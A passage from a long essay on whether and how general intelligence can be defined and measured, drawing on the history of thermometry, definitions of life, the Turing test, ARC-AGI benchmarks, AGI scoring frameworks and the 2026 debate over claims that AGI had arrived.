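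Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. No round required a finished definition of temperature, but experimenters did need some clear cases, since no one would have accepted a thermometer that read higher in ice than in boiling water, and marks that other laboratories could reproduce. They also needed different kinds of thermometer that worked over the same range, because they could not have discovered that one kind was wrong without comparing it with another. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers, and all of them gave readings near −40°C.

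Physicists were also lucky. NYU's notes point out that several types of thermometer might each have been consistent and still disagreed with one another, or that every type might have failed Regnault's test. Instruments can also agree without being well founded. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang, whom NYU quotes, thinks the alternatives offered by Wedgwood's critics were no better established than his clay, and that their main strength was agreeing with each other.

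### One example of life

Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, argue that people will never settle on a definition of life until there is a theory of living things. They compare the problem to defining water before chemistry. Someone could have described water as a wet, odourless, tasteless liquid that quenches thirst, but another liquid might have fit the description, and other people would have listed other properties. Nobody could tell which properties were essential until molecular theory identified water as H₂O, whether liquid, ice or steam.

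Definitions of life have the same problem. It is hard to exclude fire from a definition based on metabolism. A popular definition requires a self-sustaining chemical system "capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution", but a mule is alive and can't reproduce. That definition is also hard to apply on another planet, because nobody knows how long to wait for something to evolve.

In 1976 two Viking spacecraft looked for life on Mars. The head of the biology team later wrote that one experiment's results, taken alone, would almost certainly have counted as presumptive evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and many scientists took that as decisive. That instrument was never meant to test for life, and it now appears it would have missed about a million bacteria in a gram of soil.

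Cleland and Chyba make a good case against a final definition of life, but a weaker one against provisional definitions. Chemists learned what water is made of by experimenting on samples they had picked out by taste and appearance. Cleland and Chyba themselves hope that laboratories will make candidate living systems, and somebody will need a rough idea of life to decide what counts as one.

They also hope to find life that arose independently somewhere else, because all known life on Earth is related. The comparison with general intelligence is closest here, because people are the only agreed sample of it, whereas De Luc and Regnault had thousands of hot and cold things to measure. Human intelligence comes with a long childhood, a body, emotions and language, and nobody can tell from one sample which of these a general intelligence needs and which are accidents of how people evolved.

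### Meaning a thing by pointing at it

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that a word can refer to something definite even if nobody can define it. People point to samples, such as the liquid in a nearby lake, and use "water" for whatever is the same kind of stuff, without having to know what makes it the same. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contained a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition. On his account, a visitor from Earth who called it water would be wrong, even in 1750, when no chemist could have shown the mistake.

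In *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term 'life'* (2022), Cleland uses this argument against a colleague who wanted to drop the word unless someone could define it. She replies that many astrobiologists look for planets with liquid water, yet "water" has no definition either. "H₂O" does not define it, because a single H₂O molecule has no temperature. Primordial Scoop's *Thoughts on Benner's "Life, the Universe, and the Scientific Method"* (2022) adds that what people call water is mostly but not entirely H₂O. Referring by samples also lets people disagree about the same thing. Alchemists thought water was an indivisible element, and in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology* (2022), Cleland says they were wrong about the same stuff that chemists now explain. If each group had used "water" to mean only what its theory described, the alchemists would not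 have been mistaken about water.

"General intelligence" could similarly mean whatever it is in people that lets them learn law, cookery and physics, and researchers could study it before they knew what it was. But the abilities involved might not share a single nature. People called both jadeite and nephrite "jade" before chemical analysis and the microscope showed that they were different minerals. Learning law and finding one's way around an unfamiliar kitchen could also turn out to depend on different abilities.

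Suppose a machine can do everything people can but works in a completely different way. If "general intelligence" refers to a mechanism in people, the machine doesn't have it, just as the liquid on Putnam's planet isn't water. Most people who argue about AGI would find that conclusion odd, because they mainly want to know what the machine can do.

### What the tests test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, started from measurements instead of samples. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote. He meant this more modestly than its reputation suggests, as a narrow starting point to be used "until further scientific observation" allowed psychologists to extend it. He already had observations showing that people who took the same test twice got similar scores, and that a different test ranked them in roughly the same order.

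Four years later, Bridgman proposed that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it, which would have made Boring's starting point permanent. According to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, psychologists took up Bridgman's idea far more eagerly than physicists did. The idea has two well-known faults.

One fault of defining a concept by the procedure that measures it is that each new procedure defines a new concept. Green's *Operationism again* traces this criticism to L. J. Russell in 1928. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought such definitions would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature. An intelligence test with one altered question would measure a new kind of intelligence. Regnault's two mercury thermometers would have measured two different quantities, so he could not have discovered that they disagreed.

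The other fault is that if a procedure defines a thing, it can't fail to measure that thing. If someone defined intelligence as shoe size, a foot gauge would be a perfect intelligence test. People can ask whether a test is valid only if they mean more by "intelligence" than a score on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Uljana Feest finds a milder view in the work of later psychologists, who used operational definitions to say, partially and provisionally, which evidence they would count. Boring's remark makes sense as a definition of this kind.

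Boring attributed the agreement between tests to a "common factor". He compared this factor to power in physics, and special abilities such as arithmetic to machines that run on that power. He thought the competent army surgeons who had scored low on the tests had taken longer to acquire their skill. Charles Spearman had proposed a similar general factor in 1904, which psychologists now write as *g*. They still dispute whether *g* causes the scores or only summarizes them.

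The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the scores could correlate even if they had no common cause. Suppose people have 100 small abilities that are equally important and unrelated, and each test draws on 50 at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, which gives a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. A statistician would extract a strong general factor, but it would only summarise the scores, not cause them, because no single ability contributes to every test.

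Correlations alone cannot settle the dispute, because both accounts can explain the same pattern. If *g* has one cause, someone trying to build general intelligence might find it and copy it, but if *g* is a summary, they may need to assemble many parts. In either case, *g* describes how people *differ*. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no *g*, but people could still learn law, cookery and physics.

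In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann (1922) mocked intelligence testers by imagining a committee of sports experts who had to measure, in under an hour, any man's athletic capacity for his whole career. The physicist Max Tegmark later made a similar joke about an "athletic quotient" that would predict the winner of every Olympic event. People who run fast often jump far too, but a champion weightlifter would make a poor gymnast.

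### The Wright brothers

Engineers sometimes answer this with the example of aeroplanes. John Vastola (2025), on the blog *Theories of Intelligence*, reports that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made the comparison in a talk. The Wright brothers began with gliders, made short powered flights in 1903, and by 1905 could stay up for more than half an hour. They never had to define flying precisely, and a definition probably would not have helped. People could argue about whether the machine *really* flew, since it was clumsier than any bird, but they could see that it was in the air.

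The example is convincing on its main point, but the Wrights had more guidance than it suggests. They could measure each flight in feet and seconds, so they knew whether a change had helped. They also had some theory, and in 1901 they built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes because the published lift figures had proved unreliable. And they knew what kind of flying they wanted, which balloons could not provide. Balloons had carried people since 1783, but a better one would not have brought the brothers closer to an aeroplane. Deutsch argues in much the same way that improving today's AI does not bring us closer to AGI. Continued progress in AI does not refute him, because balloons also improved without becoming aeroplanes.

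People did need a definition to decide who had flown first. Many Brazilians credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, whose aeroplane took off on its own wheels in Paris in 1906, while the Wrights' machine had started from a rail. The facts are largely agreed, so the answer depends on whether the definition of a flight requires an unassisted take-off, and the choice of definition made no difference to how well either machine flew.

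Flight is a reasonable guide for someone who wants to build a general intelligence, as long as there is some way to tell aeroplanes from balloons. Someone who wants to explain intelligence is closer to a biologist who has only one example of life to study. Building could then come before explaining, because a working machine might provide the second example that the theory needs. But people who doubt that language models are intelligent will not accept them as that example, which raises Meno's question of how we can recognise what we are looking for if we don't already know what it is.

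Temperature is the most encouraging comparison for measuring progress, but it holds only if different tests of intelligence keep agreeing. Among people they mostly do, perhaps because people have such similar brains. But a machine can beat the world chess champion and be unable to read a newspaper, so using human tests on machines is like using a mercury thermometer well outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Regnault compared thermometers with one another, and researchers can likewise check whether different tests of the same ability rank machines in the same order. If the rankings keep diverging, general intelligence may not be a single quantity.

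### Replacing a word instead of analysing it

In 1950, the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that works better for some purpose. The new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old word, but not necessarily all. It should also have exact rules for its use, help people state general laws or theorems (which Carnap called fruitfulness), and be as simple as the other requirements allow.

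In one of his examples, temperature replaces "warm". On a winter morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both, and people trust the thermometer. In another, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of "fish", which once included whales, with a narrower one because the animals it covers have much more in common.

An explication doesn't have to mean the same as the word it replaces, so the paradox of analysis does not arise. Unlike a strict operational definition, it can fail if nobody finds a use for it. People can also adopt an explication before they have a theory of the thing it defines. According to a passage that MIRI quotes, mathematicians used the square root of −1 for two centuries before they could say what it meant, because it shortened their work and gave correct results.

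MIRI's working definition of intelligence shows how people revise an explication. It began as Legg and Hutter's phrase about achieving goals. MIRI then considered two agents that achieve their goals equally well, and decided that the one needing far fewer resources seemed more intelligent. The revised definition divides ability by the resources used. Legg and Hutter's example of a small-brained rat is awkward for this definition, since a rat that only matched a human's ability would count as more intelligent than the human. Carnap would have asked whether the new concept was useful enough to make up for that. Legg and Hutter's formula is more exact and has led to several theorems, but it depends on a reference machine, which makes it less like the everyday idea.

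The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication can change the subject. Someone who asks whether a machine is intelligent, and hears that it scores 0.256 on a formula, may fairly say that this wasn't the question. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the state required merchants to have fish oil inspected. A naturalist testified that whales were not fish, but the jury decided that they were for this purpose.

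## Tests offered as definitions, and what happened when machines passed them

The jury in the whale oil case could settle it by choosing a definition because nobody disputed the facts about whales. People who propose a test for general intelligence hope that if everyone accepts the test in advance, the only question left will be whether a machine has passed. Machines have since passed several such tests, but people still disagree about whether machines have general intelligence.

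### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test with no intelligence at all. It is a detailed version of the table Shannon and McCarthy had imagined. Suppose a conversation can run to 10,000 characters, drawn from 100 symbols. The programmers list every possible string of that length and keep the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply from it.

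There are 100 choices for each of 10,000 characters, so the list starts with 100¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, or 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Removing the nonsense still leaves far too many to store. Even a list of every 40-character string would have 10⁸⁰ entries, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block was attacking a careful version of the idea that intelligence is behaviour. This version equates intelligence with the *capacity* to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity for any conversation of the permitted length, but its programmers did all the thinking, and Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. Legg and Hutter, who are willing to call such a table intelligent, would reject this conclusion.

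The usual reply is that a judge can limit the size of the program. A one-terabyte disk holds about 10¹² characters, enough to store 100 million conversations of 10,000 characters each in full. A judge who talks freely will say something that isn't in any of them within a few remarks. If a program that fits on the disk still answers sensibly, it must be composing its replies. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this reply in 2007, treating the test as a kind of statistical proof.

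Block replied that the size of the universe determines which machines can exist, but is an odd thing to include in the meaning of "intelligent". Anyone who adds a size limit to the definition also admits that the inside of the machine matters, which is what Block wanted to show. He seems to be right about definitions. The size limit still helps someone who only wants a practical sign of intelligence, but it excludes only the lookup table, and a small program may have other ways to pass the test.

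### Winning by not answering

A machine can pass a conversational test by avoiding the questions. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa, fooled about a third of its judges in conversations of a few minutes. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* reprints part of its exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4" and tried to change the subject.

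Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better controlled trial in 2025. They kept Turing's three-player arrangement. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, more often than they chose the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was chosen in 56 per cent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns remarks back into questions, was chosen in 23 per cent, slightly more than the 21 per cent for GPT-4o.

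The interrogators were right only 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. Machines have done what he predicted, about 25 years later than he expected.

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games when Jones and Bergen told it to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, it won only 36 per cent. Its knowledge of history or algebra was the same in both conditions, so the persona can't have made it more intelligent in any sense that matters to the AGI debate, only better at impersonation. The lower score doesn't show that the model lacked intelligence either, since a thinking machine can lose the game.

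Researchers had anticipated this weakness and designed replacements. The best known was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and others built from sentences like "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A machine has to say who feared violence. If "advocated" replaces "feared", the answer switches from the councilmen to the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't help, a web search helps little, and a chatbot can't avoid the question with a joke. In a 2016 contest, according to Scientific American, the best of four systems got 58 per cent of 60 questions right. Researchers regarded 90 per cent as a pass.

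By 2019, language models with extra training on similar problems had scored above 90 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Two of the people behind the challenge, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later helped write an article conceding its defeat, but they did not conclude that machines now had common sense.

### Three versions of the same idea

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 as a practical stand-in for his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, so Chollet hoped memorised answers would be of little use.

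There are now three versions, which ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs them, calls ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3.

| Version | Released | Best machine score near its release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (first competition, 2020) | About 98% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | Over 80% by early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |

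In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on the first version of the ARC-AGI test. On the second, released three months later, the same system scored about 4 per cent. People also found the new puzzles harder, but each puzzle had been solved by at least two testers within two tries.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". The third uses games instead of grids. A player enters an unfamiliar two-dimensional environment without instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

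GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, has two scores on this test because ARC Prize ran it with two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model, which controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write down. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

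Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter and 35.2 per cent in the Standard harness. More effort didn't always raise the score, since "low" effort scored 17.5 per cent in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the ordinary harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Turning on two memory settings raised an earlier model's score, that of GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest here, but its complaint is reasonable. The people who took ARC Prize's test kept their memories. A chess player who forgot their whole analysis after every move and had only a few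 scribbled notes would play badly, and nobody would conclude that they were stupid.

ARC Prize also has reasons for its rule, since a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with one. The Standard score is also the only one comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared 99.9 with 7.8. TNW adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2 per cent without it. Anyone who defines AGI by a score on this test would have to say whether the candidate is the model alone or the model with its software.

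They would also have to say whom to compare it with. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the environments, but that doesn't mean a typical person can solve every one. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. Astra's headline scores come from different games, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an average person would not score 100 per cent.

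ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". What counts as efficient depends on whether one measures actions or money. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in the Provider Adapter, and needed about half as many on average. But it did very badly on cost. Its best Standard run cost $26,098 for the set, while the human testers cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in actions to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that this was wrong for Astra.

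But it does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it describes the games as closed and deterministic, unlike the open-ended real world. OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

### Definitions that come with a score

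Passing one test is a weak definition of general intelligence. Two groups of researchers have tried to write definitions that cover many abilities and still produce a test result.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system on performance and on breadth. An *emerging* system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A *competent* one matches at least the median skilled adult. *Expert* and *virtuoso* systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a *superhuman* one outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as general but only emerging, and they thought nobody had yet built a competent AGI.

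This ends one kind of pointless quarrel, in which one person says a chatbot can discuss anything and another says it does so badly. But the paper doesn't fix the list of tasks. Suppose a system beats 95 per cent of skilled adults at legal work and 30 per cent of them at bookkeeping. It is competent at half of its tasks if law and bookkeeping count as one each, but at nine out of ten if someone divides law into nine branches.

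Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, notes that this approach looks at problem-solving ability and ignores mechanisms. Xu prefers to require learning, so a machine that only carries out its programmers' solutions is not intelligent, however skilled it is. Block's table would fail this definition. *Levels of AGI* addresses the table less directly, by including the ability to learn new skills among the tasks.

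*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

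| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

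The zeros for storage mean that neither model could retain new information long term, such as a story or a user's correction. The breakdown is more informative than the total because it shows where GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 and where it did not improve at all.

Adding up the ten scores assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Different weights would not change the total much. If long-term storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get 51 instead of 57. But GPT-5 scored 0 on long-term storage, so it would get 0 overall if a mind were only as general as its weakest ability.

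Henry Molaison could hardly form any new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he later scored above average on an intelligence test. He would have lost most of the 10 per cent for storage, yet few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. He also couldn't have held down most jobs. Whether a machine with the same gap should count as generally intelligent depends on why someone is asking.

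Another difficulty is that the theory groups abilities by how they vary among *people*, and machines' abilities may group differently. Google DeepMind also drew on human psychology for the framework it published in March 2026, but produced a different list. Fortune (2026) reports that it also has ten faculties, including attention and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues treat understanding other minds as a small part of reasoning, which makes up one tenth of their framework, and give another tenth to speed.

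Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, and say that their definition is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". A model could solve one published set of questions without being able to do the task they came from. Anybody can check a model by hand and add whatever tests are best at the time. That makes the definition harder to train for than a fixed exam, but two honest testers could give the same model different scores. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. So when people began to announce that AGI had arrived, the most detailed scoring scheme had no published result for the model they meant.

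### September 2026

At the launch of Astra, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Live Science quotes the remarks in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In an interview he went further, saying that, for him personally, "I do think we're there". The following Sunday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared on X that AGI had arrived. He mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

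The AGI Society, a body of AGI researchers, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore assessed Astra against tests that other people had proposed, from Turing's game and the coffee test to ten tasks by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage had said that success at eight of these tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

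Many of these tests had no results for Astra. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the society could list only results from earlier GPT models. It also cautioned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it.

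Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society concluded the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was an AGI. This is weaker than concluding that Astra isn't one, because nobody had tried it on some of the tests. The verdict seems right for claims made without a definition, but it leaves largely unclear what further evidence would be enough, since the society also says there is no generally accepted test.

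In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed three people who disagreed about what to look for. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which could barely write but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. More test scores would not settle their disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas cares about breadth, Bach about how much data a system needs to learn, and Goertzel about originality.

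### Moving the goalposts

The consultancy Forrester accuses the critics of shifting their ground. In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, its example is Marcus, who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks, some of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. (It is no kinder to Huang, whose announcement it thinks sounded like marketing.)

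This complaint is old. Researchers use the term *AI effect* for people's tendency to stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a program has it, and chess is the usual example. Xu's explanation, which is fairer to the critics, is that people look back at a solved problem and notice that the developers solved it and the machine only carried out their solution. That fits chess programs whose developers supplied the value of a knight, but it fits Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 much less well, since OpenAI's programmers can't have written rules for games they had not seen.

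Standards for human intelligence change too. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova remarks that before encyclopedias and the internet, knowing many facts by heart counted as a hallmark of intelligence. Schools now put less emphasis on memorised dates, and nobody accuses them of unfairly changing the standard.

On the other reading, the critics were right to drop the tests, because each was a proxy that stopped tracking its target once developers trained systems to do well on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure. Suppose a teacher estimates how many of 2,000 French words a class knows by asking for 20 of them. If the pupils find out which 20 and learn them, they will all get full marks and the teacher will learn nothing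 about the other 1,980, even though the test hasn't changed and the pupils do know the 20 words.

Both readings predict that critics will reject a test soon after a machine passes it, so the rejection is no evidence for either. But if critics have moved the goalposts, a machine that passes should also have the wider ability the test was meant to measure. If the test has failed as a proxy, the machine should do much worse on other measures of that ability.

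### What would tell the two apart

The dispute is over what psychologists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. Makers of AI tests have often neglected it. In 2025 a group led by researchers at Oxford had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About half of those that claimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, did not define it clearly, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Given these flaws, it isn't surprising that people keep changing their minds about what a high score means.

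One way to judge whether people moved the goalposts is to check what they said before the result came in. ARC Prize warned about perfect scores at its launch, and Levesque turned against the Turing test years before Jones and Bergen's trial. The Winograd challenge looks more like a case of moved goalposts, since researchers had set the pass mark at 90 per cent and then declined to draw the conclusion when machines reached it. They may have learned from the machines' success that they were wrong about what the sentences required. That is a legitimate reason to reject the test, but they should then be able to name something the machine ought to be able to do and can't.

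A second check is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand arithmetic problems to match a well-known school-level set that might have been in models' training data. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did about as well on both. So the same high score on the old set was misleading for some models but not others, and nobody could have told which from the score alone.

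Chollet and his colleagues designed the second version of ARC with the weaknesses of existing systems in mind, so those systems were likely to do badly on it even if the first version still measured something general. The fall in scores from 76 per cent to 4 per cent is therefore weaker evidence against the first version than it looks. In a fairer trial, designers would write new games for people without trying them on any machine, and only then test Astra on them.

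The third check, which Regnault used on thermometers, is to compare different tests. The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3. It also ranked below Sol on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. According to TNW, the firm has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, to make it harder to game. If two tests of general ability disagree that much about the same model, at least one of them is measuring something narrower. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whom Information Age quotes, thinks that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that there may never be a single test for general intelligence.

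These comparisons are only as reliable as the figures behind them, and developers can choose which figures to publish. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five numbers in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns a test under slightly different conditions until the number improves. Others attribute the changes to the normal confusion of a launch. Either way, outsiders who don't know how many times a company ran a test can't tell whether the published result is typical or the best of twenty.

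The last check is to remove whatever the test-taker might be relying on instead of the ability. An IEEE Spectrum article describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to people's unconscious movements. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they could not answer themselves, the horse could no longer get them right. Removing the persona from GPT-4.5 was a similar check, and its result is the best evidence that the five-minute Turing test had become a poor proxy. The evidence for Astra points the other way. ARC Prize's records show that it wrote down where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should come next, roughly as the designers hoped a successful player would. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by this, but said that the key question was how robust the ability is and that he expected plenty of trouble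 with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will be here when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By this standard, each new version of ARC is part of a search for remaining gaps, and Chollet can change the test without changing the goal, provided ordinary people really do find the tasks easy. But nobody can say how long the search has to go on, and a machine with a single blind spot would never qualify, whatever else it could do. People also fail at tasks that are easy for machines, such as multiplying two 40-digit numbers in their heads, and we don't accept this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

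## Judging by results in the world

The arguments over ARC and the Turing test were about what a score means. Some people would rather use an outcome-based definition, which picks out a system by its effects in the world, whatever its design or test scores. People can tell that a machine has taken over a firm's accounts or designed a working drug without a theory of intelligence.

### Predicting the end of a game

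Yudkowsky gave an early version of this view in 2008, in *Belief in Intelligence*. He asks what he means by calling the chess champion Garry Kasparov a better player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. He can't predict either man's moves, and his own chess is too weak to tell them apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. But he expects Kasparov to beat Mr. G, and a draw or a loss would count against his belief that Kasparov is better.

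He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He doesn't know which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another district, even though every turn might be different. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, drives well enough and knows the city.

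So people can have good reasons to expect a result without knowing how anyone will produce it. In the dispute about order, this means that someone can believe a machine is very capable, and be proved wrong, without knowing how it works. But the prediction depends on knowing the machine's goal. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could watch Kasparov win and not be able to tell that he had won.

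### Counting in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this. His method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the more impressive the result. The score in bits is the number of times the full list must be halved to get down to that share.

Suppose a house has ten lamps, each with its own switch, and the owner wants as many on as possible. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to set the switches, and only one turns on every lamp, so achieving that outcome scores 10 bits. With nine lamps on, 11 settings are at least as good, and the score is about 6.5 bits. With five on, 638 settings are at least as good, and the score is only 0.7 bits, a typical result of flipping the switches at random.

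The calculation also deals with an objection to the airport example. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost of the essay, pointed out that people can't predict a single toss of a fair coin but can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads. That doesn't make the coin intelligent. On Yudkowsky's measure, a coin that lands heads between 40 and 60 times in 100 tosses scores only about a twentieth of a bit, because about 96 per cent of all possible sequences fall in that range.

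The person measuring has to supply a ranking of outcomes and a way to count them, and the score depends on both. If the owner wanted the house dark, turning on all ten lamps would be the worst possible outcome and would score zero. Counting outcomes is easy for switches but very hard for the possible states of a national economy. Legg and Hutter needed a reference machine for much the same reason.

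Sometimes nobody knows what an agent wants, and any string of 30 coin tosses could be exactly what some mind was hoping for. Yudkowsky proposes using part of the evidence to work out the agent's goal, then checking whether that goal predicts the rest. If it doesn't, there is no reason to treat the thing as an agent. He concedes that nobody will be able to calculate the score for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

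Readers found cases in which the number of bits doesn't match the difficulty of the task. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined having to output 10 million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, but a program of a few lines can do it. Producing 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder, but it counts as fewer bits because many more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see the short program at once. Someone who could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than the song.

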